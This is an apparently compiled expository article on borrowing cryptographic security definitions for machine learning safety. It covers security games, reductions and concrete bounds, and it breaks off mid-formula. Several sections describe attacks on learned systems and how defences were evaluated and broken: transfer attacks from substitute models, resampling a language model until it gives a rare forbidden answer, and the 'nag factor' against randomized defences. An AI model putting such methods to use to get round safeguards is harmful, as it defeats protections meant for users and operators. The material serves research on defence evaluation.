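# Cryptographic-style security definitions for machine learning safety

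## How cryptography defines security

Cryptography is the study of communication and computation in the presence of people who want to spy on them or disrupt them. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have called a system secure if every attacker within a stated limit on resources, whatever method it uses, has only a tiny probability of success. Machine learning, in which a program (the model) acquires its behaviour by training on data, has no settled definition of this kind for safety. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford, Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, complained that machine learning papers very rarely define what they are doing, and proposed that the field adopt the cryptographers' method. Researchers would first define the task, give a mathematical description of the *adversary* (any algorithm that tries to make the system fail), and define what counts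 as a trustworthy solution. They would then build a system and prove, under stated assumptions, that it meets the definition.

Researchers who test a model usually report an average. They pick a distribution $D$, a source of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$, and estimate how often the model $h$ errs on fresh examples from that source:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,].$$

This is the *average-case failure rate*. The cryptographic claim has a different shape:

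$$\text{for every efficient adversary } A:\qquad \Pr[\,A \text{ wins}\,]\;\le\;\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The probability in the definition is over the random choices of the system and the adversary, not over a distribution of inputs. The number $n$ is the *security parameter*, typically the length of a key, which the designer can increase freely. An adversary is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. A function is *negligible* if, for every positive polynomial $p$, it is smaller than $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough.

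A low failure rate on $D$ does not imply security against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in their MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, give the example of a language model with 99% accuracy on the benchmarks for a task, and a patient who wants to know whether its diagnosis from one particular medical file is correct. The patient cannot determine this from the benchmark score. The score gives even less assurance against an attacker, who can look for an input on which the model fails and to which $D$ gives almost no weight, and submit it every time. The converse does hold, because drawing an input from $D$ and submitting it is itself an attack. A system that resists every efficient adversary therefore also has a tiny failure rate on every distribution that an efficient program can sample.

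### Forging an authentication code

A *security game* is an exact procedure in which an adversary interacts with a system and either wins or loses. A standard example concerns message authentication codes, or MACs. Two parties share a secret key $k$. The sender computes a short tag $t$ from the key and the message $m$ and sends both; the receiver, who holds the same key, runs a checking procedure that accepts or rejects the pair. The scheme should always accept honest tags, and nobody without the key should be able to produce a valid one. George Mason University's *Lecture 3*, from a course on information security, turns the second requirement into a game between the adversary and a "challenger" who operates the scheme:

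1. The challenger draws a random key $k$ of the length that $n$ dictates.
2. The adversary sends the challenger any messages it likes, one after another, and receives the correct tag for each. Call the set of these messages $Q$.
3. The adversary outputs a pair $(m,t)$. It wins if the checking procedure accepts the pair and $m$ is not in $Q$.

The last line is the *winning condition*, a yes-or-no test that requires no judgement. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary wins with at most negligible probability.

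The adversary picks the messages in step 2 because the designer cannot know what future users will authenticate, or which of their messages an eavesdropper will see. Any new message counts as a forgery, even a meaningless string of bits, since some applications authenticate random strings. Returning a pair the adversary has already received does not count, because anyone can record a message and send it again later, and no MAC can prevent that. Applications have to handle replay themselves, for example by adding a counter or a timestamp.

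Some plausible schemes lose this game. Suppose messages consist of two blocks, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and let $F$ be a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles one block at a time. To make a tag, the scheme draws a random block $r$, computes $t_1=F(k,\,m_1\oplus r)$ and then $t_2=F(k,\,t_1\oplus m_2)$, and outputs $(r,t_2)$. (The sign $\oplus$ means adding bit by bit without carrying, so adding the same block twice cancels it.) The adversary asks for one tag, on $(m_1,m_2)$. It then picks any other first block $m_1^*$ and sets $r^*=r\oplus m_1\oplus m_1^*$. Because $m_1^*\oplus r^*=m_1\oplus r$, the cipher receives the same input as before, so $t_1$ and $t_2$ are unchanged and $(r^*,t_2)$ is a valid tag for $(m_1^*,m_2)$. The adversary wins with certainty after a single query, without learning anything about $k$. If the first block is a header, the adversary can use this attack to rewrite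 it. Removing the randomness fixes the scheme. If $r$ is fixed at zero and messages that aren't exactly two blocks long are rejected, the construction is secure as long as $F$ is.

An adversary can always guess, so security definitions measure its *advantage*, which is how far its probability of winning exceeds what it could achieve without skill. With tags of $n$ bits, a blind guess succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, which is already negligible, and Bellare's lecture slides, which write the forgery game out as code, simply define the advantage as the probability of winning. In the usual game for encryption, described in *Quantum Learning Algorithms and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Poremba, 2017), the adversary submits two messages, the challenger flips a coin to choose which one to encrypt, and the adversary must say which it was. A guess wins half the time, so the advantage is the distance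 between the adversary's probability of winning and one half. The idea is as old as these definitions. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) say an adversary has an advantage of $\varepsilon$ if it can guess a yes-or-no fact about the hidden message with probability above $p+\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the probability of being right by always giving the likelier answer.

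The adversary's access is a separate choice in a security definition, and a claim of security is incomplete without it because the guarantee depends on it. The encryption game can let the adversary request encryptions of messages it chooses, or decryptions as well. Poremba distinguishes an adversary who may request decryptions only before seeing the challenge (a "lunchtime attack", as if someone had borrowed an unattended machine) from one who may also request them afterwards, for anything except the challenge itself.

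Designers can make an attacker's chance of success tiny by increasing the security parameter, such as the key length. Each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to search and adds almost no work for honest users.

### The order of the choices

The definition imposes a sequence. The designer publishes the scheme. Someone who has studied every detail of it then writes the adversary. Only after that does the challenger draw the key, and whatever other coins the scheme and the adversary need fall during play. Written out for a scheme $\Pi$, the claim is

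$$\exists\,\Pi\;\;\forall\,A\;:\;\;\Pr_{k,\ \text{coins}}[\,A\text{ wins against }\Pi\,]\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

If the definition fixes the adversary before the system, it makes the much weaker claim that for each attack there is some system that withstands it. A designer can often satisfy this by blocking the attack at hand, but the next attacker can use a different one. Goldwasser's Oxford lecture gives an example from image recognition, where some defences work provided that the attacker alters images only in certain ways. An attacker can make other changes, such as sticking a patch on a stop sign.

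Drawing the key before choosing the adversary makes the definition impossible for any scheme to satisfy. For each key $k$, there is a short, fast program with $k$ written into its code that forges every time. Nobody knows which program it is, but "for every efficient adversary" includes programs that nobody can identify. If the key is drawn last, a program that contains one fixed guess at the key is right only with probability $2^{-n}$.

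Something similar happens when there is no key. A hash function compresses inputs of any length to a string of fixed length, say 256 bits, and users rely on nobody being able to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, so for any fixed function, some very short program immediately prints one. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that human beings may simply be unable to write that program down. People mean that no algorithm *known to man* finds a collision, but that is not a mathematical statement. Textbooks fix this by defining a family of hash functions and letting a random, public key select one after the adversary is chosen. In practice, according to the George Mason University notes, everyone uses a single function such as SHA-256 and accepts the gap between theory and practice.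 Similarly, if a harmful input exists for a trained model with fixed weights, so does a short program that prints it.

### What a reduction proves

A claim about every efficient adversary covers infinitely many algorithms, including ones nobody has invented, so testing cannot establish it. Cryptographers prove such claims indirectly with a *reduction*, which shows that any successful attack on the system could be turned into a solution to a problem they assume is hard.

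In the simplest MAC, for one-block messages, the tag is $t=F(k,m)$. The security proof assumes that $F$ is *pseudorandom*, meaning that no efficient algorithm that can query $F$ under a secret random key can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are purely random. Suppose that some efficient adversary $A$ forges tags with noticeable probability. We can then use $A$ to build an efficient algorithm $B$ that can query a function $g$, which is either $F$ under a secret random key or purely random. $B$ runs $A$ and answers each of its tag requests by querying $g$. When $A$ outputs a forgery $(m,t)$ on a new message $m$, $B$ checks whether $g(m)=t$. If $g$ is $F$, then $A$ is attacking the real MAC, so the check succeeds with noticeable probability. If $g$ is purely random, $g(m)$ is independent of everything $A$ has seen, so the check succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the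 tag length in bits. $B$ can therefore distinguish the two cases, which contradicts the assumption. The proof doesn't depend on how $A$ works, so it applies to every efficient adversary.

The security proof still depends on a *hardness assumption*, the unproved but well-tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves the given problem. Further reductions can replace this assumption with a more basic one. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan start with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and use them to build generators of random-looking bits, then pseudorandom functions, and finally MACs and encryption. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so their existence has to be assumed. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the central open problem of complexity theory. The course quotes Silvio Micali's verdict that "Either way, science wins", since either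 the system is secure or someone has solved a famous problem.

Assumptions sometimes fail. RSA, long the best-known public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large integers, and in 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm for factoring. A reduction to factoring is still valid, but its premise that factoring is hard is false against an attacker with a large enough quantum computer.

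A reduction also covers only the game it was proved for. The forgery game does not require privacy, so a MAC can satisfy the definition even if its tag contains the whole message in readable form. A designer who encrypts a message and attaches such a tag of the message to the ciphertext reveals the message, even though all the proofs still hold.

Rogaway also used reductions to get around the problem of the unkeyed hash function. The usual theorem is that if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then an effective collision-finder exists. For a fixed hash function, such a collision-finder always exists, so the theorem is trivially true. Rogaway's version gives an explicit way to turn an attack on the protocol into a collision-finder, so anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision. This assurance is weaker than a bound over all adversaries because it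 depends on what people have so far been unable to do, but it applies to the systems people actually use.

### From Kerckhoffs to Goldwasser and Micali

Cryptographers assume that the adversary may know a system's design, a rule that predates the mathematical definitions of security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else should count as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should keep few of them and make them easy to replace. A compromised key can be changed in a moment, while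 a compromised design may take years to replace. The formal definition expresses the principle through the order of its quantifiers, fixing the scheme first and then requiring security against every allowed adversary, including those designed with knowledge of the scheme.

Shannon also gave the first mathematical definition of secrecy, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The work goes back to a classified report of 1945, and Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, argues that Shannon developed information theory in support of the cryptography and not, as the order of publication suggests, the other way round. A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if intercepting the ciphertext $c$ leaves the probability of every possible message where it was:

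$$\Pr[\,m \mid c\,]=\Pr[\,m\,].$$

This definition doesn't need to limit the attacker's computing power, because the ciphertext carries no information about the message. Adding a random key to the message bit by bit meets the definition, but this is impractical for most uses because the key must be as long as the message and the parties can use it only once.

Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in the 1970s, gave up on security against attackers with unlimited computing power. It uses functions that anyone can compute but that only the holder of a secret can feasibly invert. Michael Rabin's version encrypts $m$ as $m^2$ modulo $n$, where $n$ (here a public number and not the security parameter) is the product of two secret primes. Rabin gave a reduction showing that anyone who can extract square roots modulo $n$ can also factor $n$. Someone with a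 box that extracts these roots can pick a random $i$ and give the box $i^2$. Every such square has four roots and is the same whichever root was picked, so half the time the box returns a root $j$ other than $i$ and $-i$. The greatest common divisor of $n$ and $j-i$ is then one of the secret primes. With $n=77$ and $i=10$, the box receives 23 and might return 45; the difference is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 77 and 35 is 7.

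Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, raised two objections to this argument. The first was that the reduction feeds the box *random* numbers, but the messages people send are not random. If real messages, such as English sentences, make up a vanishing share of all numbers modulo $n$, then a box that decrypts only real messages breaks the cipher completely but does not help with factoring. Hardness averaged over random numbers therefore does not guarantee that real messages are secure. The second objection was that a function can be hard to invert and still leak part of its input. In the 1982 paper they compare such encryption to a handkerchief over the face. An onlooker can still recognise his own mother or a close friend, and can see the height and hair colour of people he cannot identify.

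Their definition involves two efficient adversaries. A "message-finder" looks for two messages whose encryptions are distinguishable, and a "line-tapper" receives an encryption of one of them and tries to tell which it is. The system is secure if no efficient message-finder can find a pair on which an efficient line-tapper does noticeably better than chance. A cipher that always encrypts a given message the same way fails when the encryption key is public, since the line-tapper can encrypt both candidates and compare the results with what it received. Encryption therefore has to be random. In their scheme, the public key is $n$ together with a number $y$ that is not a square modulo $n$. To send a 0, the sender picks a random $x$ and transmits $x^2$; to send a 1, the sender transmits $yx^2$ instead. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily tell squares from non-squares. Others can rule out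 some candidates with a simple test, but no efficient method was known for the rest, a problem Gauss discussed in 1801.

The security proof starts from a line-tapper that responds differently to encryptions of two $\ell$-bit messages, $m_1$ and $m_2$. If $m_1$ is changed into $m_2$ one bit at a time, at least one step must account for at least $1/\ell$ of the total difference in response. If a number of unknown type then takes the place of that bit's encryption and the other bits are encrypted normally, the line-tapper's response reveals whether the number is a square. Goldwasser and Micali also prove that a system secure in this sense hides all partial information. For any distribution of messages, whatever an efficient adversary can compute about the message from the ciphertext, it could have computed without the ciphertext. They describe this as a "polynomially bounded version" of Shannon's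 perfect secrecy. Shannon's condition has no exceptions, but Goldwasser and Micali note that a system they call secure may well have a pair of distinguishable messages, provided that no efficient algorithm can find it.

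## Negligible success probability and the randomness behind it

A secure system leaves every efficient adversary only a negligible chance of winning, and Rosulek, in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, writes the condition as a limit. A function $f$ of the security parameter $n$ is negligible if, for every polynomial $a$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} a(n)\,f(n)=0.$$

In other words, $f$ shrinks so fast that its product with any polynomial still tends to zero. For example, $2^{-n}$, $2^{-\sqrt n}$ and $n^{-\log n}$ are negligible. The function $1/n^5$ is not, since multiplying it by $n^6$ gives $n$, which grows without limit.

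The condition is this demanding because attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $f(n)$ and the attacker makes $q(n)$ attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is at most $q(n)f(n)$, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. An efficient attacker has time for only polynomially many attempts, so $q$ is a polynomial. If $f$ is negligible, then for any polynomial $a$, the product $a(n)q(n)$ is also a polynomial, so $a(n)q(n)f(n)$ tends to zero and the attacker's overall chance is still negligible. If instead $f(n)=1/n^5$, an efficient attacker can make $n^5$ independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

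A limit describes a trend, though, and users have to pick a particular key length. One of Rosulek's examples is an attacker who guesses an $n$-bit key $n^{42}$ times. The bound $n^{42}/2^n$ tends to zero, but at $n=128$ it is about $2^{166}$, which is useless as a bound on a probability, and it does not drop below 1 until the key has about 356 bits. So it helps to work with actual numbers as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

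$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 attempts, an attacker has about a 1% chance of getting past it in 100 attempts, 63% in 10,000, and 95% in 30,000. If the chance of failure per attempt is $p=2^{-128}$, even $2^{64}$ attempts (about 18 billion billion) have only about a $2^{-64}$ chance of success. Rosulek puts the chance of a royal flush in two consecutive poker games at about $2^{-40}$, which is about 17 million times higher.

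The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If they all depend on the same coin toss, they all have the same outcome, and repeating the attack doesn't help. The security of a learned system against repeated attempts therefore depends on where its randomness comes from.

### Which randomness the probability covers

In the forgery game for authentication codes, the randomness comes from the key. The challenger draws the key once and uses it for every attempt, but the key stays hidden, and a wrong guess at a tag rules out only that tag. Learned systems have several sources of randomness, and for each one it matters whether the attacker can see the outcome of the draw and whether the system draws again at every attempt.

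A published model whose output depends only on its weights and its input has no randomness left by the time anyone attacks it. For any input $x$, the winning condition either holds or fails, so the probability that $x$ defeats the model is 0 or 1. When people who have not found a bad input call failure unlikely, they are describing their own uncertainty or the failure rate on some test set, neither of which comes from randomness in the security game. Once somebody posts a bad input, anyone who copies it wins with probability 1.

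Training is random because developers initialize the weights randomly and shuffle the data, which are themselves a sample. A security game could take the success probability over the training run if the challenger trained the model only after the adversary was chosen. Real attackers, however, arrive after training has finished. They face the same trained model at every attempt, and anyone with white-box access can read its weights.

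Black-box access hides a model's weights but gives limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, use it to find an adversarial example (an input with a small change that makes a model misclassify it), and submit that example to the target. *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* (David Evans, 2019), a set of summer-school lectures, gives success rates for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 63.3% of the examples built on substitutes worked directly on the target, compared with 3.4% on the larger ImageNet collection. When the attackers used the substitute's examples as starting points and refined them by querying the target, they succeeded about 98% of the time on both, with an average of 227 queries per example on CIFAR-10 and about 30,000 on ImageNet. Models from separate training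 runs evidently share many weak points, so keeping the outcome of one run secret does not make successful attacks rare.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random, so it may refuse a request one time and answer the same request the next. The attacker cannot predict the draw, but sees the result and gets a new draw with every request. The formula describes this situation, so an attacker can obtain a rare forbidden answer by sending the same prompt often enough. If the operator makes the model always choose the most likely word, each prompt either always works or never does, and the attacker has to vary the prompt instead of repeating it.

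Defenders sometimes add noise on purpose, as in randomized smoothing, where the system classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The attacker cannot see the noise in advance, and the system draws new noise each time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that redrawing the noise helps the attacker. If the system classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each try, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.99$, the probability of a hundred correct classifications in a row is 37%. Lucas and colleagues call this effect of repetition the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the operator draws the noise once and reuses it, the system is either always right about that image or always wrong, so repeating the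 image changes nothing. To compare the two versions, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. Against an attacker who simply resubmitted the same image, fresh noise did worse than reused noise for every number of copies per vote they tried, including the 100 that smoothing's inventors used.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether fresh noise hinders attackers who search for a bad input by running the same white-box attacks on fresh-noise and fixed-noise versions of three published defences. Smoothing was equally robust either way once the vote included about five copies, which suggests that its protection comes from the voting rather than the unpredictability. A second defence also behaved almost identically in both versions. The third, which adds noise to the image and then cleans it up with an image-generating model, did worse when the noise was completely fixed. It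 classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the fresh-noise result. With three alternating patterns, an attacker who keeps resubmitting an image still gets only three different draws.

A large number of possible noise patterns is not much protection either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make attacks exponentially harder. An attacker can often construct an input that fools the model under a moderate number of draws, and that input will usually fool it under a new draw too. In an example from Evans's lectures, a detector compared a model's answer on an image of a handwritten digit with its answer on a copy reduced to pure black and white,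 and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. To make the detector unpredictable, Evans's group drew the cut-off between black and white at random around 0.5. The attackers then optimised against three detectors at once, with cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their images had to be between 23% and 32% further from the originals than before, so the randomness made the attack somewhat harder, but by far less than a factor of the number of possible cut-offs.

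Authentication codes avoid this problem because a tag that is valid under one key has only about a $2^{-n}$ chance of being valid under another. Without this property, the number of random bits would be a poor measure of security. A learned system would need a similar secret that the defender draws once and keeps, such as a key or a model picked privately from a large family. An input that defeats the system under one value of the secret would have to almost never defeat it under another.

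### A classifier with a secret key

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) tried to build an image classifier with such a secret. They accepted that adversarial examples probably exist for any classifier and aimed only to make them hard to find without the secret bits.

Suppose there are $N$ classes of image. The defender fills a table of $N$ rows and $M$ columns with random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and keeps it secret. Each column splits the classes into two random groups, for instance cats, ships and frogs against everything else, and the defender trains one two-way classifier to tell those groups apart. Each class's row is its codeword. To classify an image, the ensemble collects the $M$ two-way answers and finds the codeword that disagrees with them in the fewest places. If they disagree in fewer than $rM$ places, where $r$ is a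 small fraction the defender chooses, the ensemble outputs that codeword's class. Otherwise it abstains by outputting the symbol $\omega$.

The security game, which Shi and colleagues call a security challenge, runs as follows:

1. The adversary knows the training data, the training algorithm and the whole design, but not the secret table $Z$. It also receives an image $x$ that the ensemble $F_Z$ classifies correctly.
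2. It submits a list of $Q$ query images and receives the ensemble's answers. It has to write the whole list before seeing any answer.
3. It outputs a change $\rho$ from an agreed set, for example one that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. It wins if $F_Z(x+\rho)\notin\{F_Z(x),\omega\}$, so forcing the ensemble to abstain does not count.

The probability of winning is over the random table, which the defender draws last, as the challenger draws the key in the forgery game.

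As in a cryptographic proof, the argument rests on an assumption about a simpler object, in this case a single two-way classifier $f_z$ that nobody can query. The vector $z$ is its random split of the classes. Suppose the adversary wants to move an image from class $y$ to class $t$, and the split puts these two on opposite sides. Shi and colleagues assume that for every allowed change $\rho$ and every $c>0$, once the number of classes is large enough,

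$$\Pr_z\,[\,f_z(x+\rho)\neq f_z(x)\,]\;\le\;1-\frac{1}{N^{c}} .$$

So even the best change fails to flip the classifier for some share $\delta$ of the random splits, and $\delta$ does not vanish quickly as $N$ grows.

The ensemble then magnifies this small failure rate. To pass off $x$ as class $t$, the adversary needs the two-way answers to match the codeword of $t$ in all but $rM$ places. The codewords of $y$ and $t$ agree in about half of the columns, where the adversary may not need to change anything. In the other half it has to flip the answer, and it fails with probability at least $\delta$. Each column therefore ends up wrong for the adversary with probability at least $\delta/2$. If $r$ is smaller than $\delta/2$, the adversary needs unusually good luck across many independent columns, and a standard inequality for sums of independent events (Hoeffding's) bounds the chance of that:

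$$\varepsilon<\exp\!\left(-2M\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2}-r\right)^2\right).$$

With $\delta=0.2$ and $r=0.05$, a thousand classifiers limit the adversary's probability of success to about 0.7% for a given target class, and reaching $2^{-128}$ would take nearly 18,000 classifiers. Shi and colleagues note that standard methods for making classifiers robust also make them err more often on ordinary images. Using those methods would force the defender to raise $r$, which weakens the bound.

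The reduction must also show that the query answers reveal almost nothing about any one column. Shi and colleagues reason that a single classifier can change the ensemble's answer only if the others leave the vote right at the threshold, which happens for very few of the $2^{M-1}$ possible strings of their answers. They treat every string as equally likely, which is doubtful because the classifiers learn to reproduce the codewords. A picture of a ship therefore yields a string close to the ship codeword, and an adversary could degrade the picture until the string lies near the threshold. The bound for an adversary who makes no queries does not need this step.

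Their evidence for the assumption itself is mixed. They trained 40 random two-way classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with image changes computed on an ordinary ten-class model. For most pairs of classes, the changes failed often enough to satisfy the assumption on most test images, but many images were vulnerable when the target was the frog class. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs look so unlike the other nine classes that each network learns something like a frog detector, whichever group the frogs are in. An adversary can choose the frog class as its target because the winning condition accepts any wrong class.

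The test was also weaker than the assumption, which covers every allowed change, not only those found using an ordinary model. With ten classes, two of them on known sides, only $2^8=256$ splits remain. An adversary who knows the data and the training algorithm could train a classifier for each split and search for a change that flips the output of most of them, a method *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes for random defences in general. More classes would help, but the task fixes their number, so a designer cannot increase this security parameter at will as they could the length of a cryptographic key.

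The proof does not cover an adversary who chooses each query based on earlier answers. According to Shi and colleagues, the direct query attacks of the time needed at least 10,000 of these adaptive queries. They tested the ensemble against ten rounds of adaptive queries and found that it held up well when $r$ was small. The test used the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error. That same year, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, advised evaluators not to rely on this method alone in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019).

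The ensemble gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the nag factor that Lucas and colleagues described in 2023 does not affect it. But this also means that a change that works once on an image keeps working until the defender replaces the secret. That requires retraining all $M$ classifiers, whereas a MAC needs only a new key.

### How far testing can go

If nobody can prove a bound on a failure probability $p$, testers can try to measure it. Suppose they run $k$ independent trials and see no failures. A run that clean happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $k$ gives

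$$k=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, testers need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million. If a single trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success also needs about $3/p$ attempts, so testers can rule out a failure rate only by making roughly as many attempts as an attacker would need to exploit it. A company that runs a hundred thousand tests and then serves a billion requests will not have seen failures in testing that occur once in ten million requests, although it should expect about a hundred of them while serving those requests.

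For $p=2^{-128}$ the rule demands about $10^{39}$ trials. At a billion trials per second, that would take some $3\times10^{22}$ years.

The result also applies only to the kind of input the testers sampled, as a benchmark score does. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains one particular string of 128 random bits will pass any number of random trials, but an attacker who knows the string can make it misbehave every time.

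Testers can do better by searching for failures the way an attacker would. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recommends this even to people who worry only about accidents. But it is hard to know whether the search was good enough. Carlini demonstrated this with a defence from a leading security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and when Carlini ran the attack code that came with the paper, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested, although an attack should lower it. The attack used in the original evaluation was faulty, and when Carlini changed one character to reverse its direction, accuracy fell to 5%.

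A claim of $2^{-128}$ therefore has to come from a proof. In a very simple example from Rosulek, a program submits guesses. For each one, the system draws a new secret string of $n$ random bits and reports whether the guess matches. Rosulek compares this system with one that always answers "no". The two behave identically unless a guess matches, and each guess has probability $2^{-n}$ of matching. A program that makes $q$ guesses can tell the systems apart with an advantage of at most $q/2^n$, whatever strategy it uses. The bound comes from counting equally likely strings, so it requires no trials. Proofs about real schemes combine counts like this with a reduction to a hardness assumption.

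Proofs and estimates on paper also have some probability of being wrong, because people make mistakes in them. *CryptAttackTester* (2024), a slide deck on checking the analysis of attacks, describes a paper from a major cryptography conference in 2017 that wrongly claimed a quantum method of finding collisions in an $n$-bit hash function with an exponent of $12n/25$, slightly below the $n/2$ for ordinary computers. One question in the slides is why anyone should believe that such errors are rare.

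### Evans's comparison and Carlini's use of it

Evans compared the standards of three fields in a keynote at a workshop on deep learning and security. The slides, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018), give the state of the art in cryptography as an attack success probability of $2^{-128}$, with proofs required. For system security they give $2^{-32}$, with proofs common. For adversarial machine learning, they list the status of proofs as "making progress?"

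Carlini borrowed the comparison, with credit to Evans, in the 2019 lecture and again in a 2021 talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*. These versions also show when each field regards a system as broken:

| Field | Expected success probability of an attack | Broken if it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| System security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ |

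On this account, cryptographers abandon a scheme if someone doubles an attacker's tiny chance of success. Machine learning researchers accepted a defence that stopped half of all attacks, and called it broken only when every attack succeeded. Many defences did not stop even half. In the 2021 talk, Carlini described a re-evaluation of 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences that reduced the accuracy of every one under attack to roughly zero.

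Carlini used the table to argue that machine learning was where cryptography had been before Shannon defined secrecy. Partly because of these success rates, Carlini thought the field had not reached the stage of cryptography in the 1990s, which already had sound definitions.

The rows measure slightly different things, and the comparison probably makes machine learning look more secure than it is. The cryptographic figure is a probability over secret keys, and it is meant to hold for every attacker within a given budget. The machine learning figure is the share of test images on which researchers' attacks succeeded. If those attacks succeed on half of a deterministic model's test images, an attacker who can choose the image succeeds every time, because each image is either vulnerable to those attacks or not.

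Both sets of slides describe the field some years ago, when most of this work concerned image classifiers. In the later talk on lessons from the field, Carlini said the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen steadily until 2020 and then barely changed for four years, although researchers had by then written more than nine thousand papers on the subject.

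## Resource bounds and the work factor

A success probability of $2^{-128}$ means little without a limit on the attacker's effort, since anyone who could try all $2^{128}$ keys would find the right one. Asymptotic definitions limit attackers to polynomial time, but this doesn't constrain attacks on a single system of fixed size. For example, AES, the most widely used block cipher, has a version with 128-bit keys. Trying every key takes at most $2^{128}$ steps, which counts as polynomial time because it is a constant. Even an attack whose running time grows polynomially with key size can be impractical. One that takes $n^{20}$ steps needs $2^{140}$ of them at $n=128$. The lecture slides *Modeling the security of cryptography, part 1* call purely asymptotic definitions "useless" for AES, or for RSA with a 1,024-bit key.

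*Concrete security* puts numbers in place of the limit. A system is $(t,q,\varepsilon)$-secure if no adversary that runs for at most $t$ steps and makes at most $q$ queries has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The slides credit the idea to Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway in 1994. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, applied it to encryption, using an advantage function that gives the best result any adversary can achieve with the stated resources:

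$$\mathrm{Adv}(t,q)=\max_{A:\ \text{time}\,\le\, t,\ \text{queries}\,\le\, q}\mathrm{Adv}(A).$$

They count queries separately from time because an attacker usually finds it harder to obtain genuine encryptions than to run a computer.

One of the methods they analysed is cipher block chaining (CBC), a common way to encrypt long messages. It splits a message into blocks of $\ell$ bits and adds each one to the previous block of ciphertext before applying the cipher, so that $c_i=F(k,\,m_i\oplus c_{i-1})$. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the best advantage that an adversary with similar resources can have in telling $F$ from a random permutation. An adversary who sees $\sigma$ blocks of CBC ciphertext then has an advantage of at most

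$$2\varepsilon'+\frac{\sigma^2-\sigma}{2^{\ell}}.$$

The second term comes from equal ciphertext blocks. If $c_i$ and $c_j$ are equal, the inputs to $F$ were equal too, and the attacker can work out $m_i\oplus m_j$ from the blocks before them. The number of pairs that might match grows with the square of $\sigma$. DES, the US standard before AES, has 64-bit blocks, so the term reaches about 1 after $2^{32}$ blocks, or 34 gigabytes, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. With the 128-bit blocks of AES, the term is only $2^{-64}$ after the same number of blocks. A longer key would not help DES, because the chance of a match depends on the block length. Bellare and colleagues also give an attack that matches the bound, so the weakness is in CBC itself and not just in the proof.

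Concrete bounds also show how much security a reduction loses. Suppose a proof turns any attack on a scheme into an attack on a hard problem, but divides the probability of success by the number of queries. If attackers can make $2^{40}$ queries and nobody can solve the hard problem with probability above $2^{-128}$, the proof guarantees only that an attack on the scheme succeeds with probability at most $2^{-88}$. This loss doesn't affect an asymptotic guarantee because the number of queries is polynomial. To recover the lost security, a designer has to use a larger security parameter, which makes the system slower.

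### Bits of security

Cryptographers often combine time and success probability into one number. A system has $b$ *bits of security* if every attack satisfies

$$\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\ge 2^{b},$$

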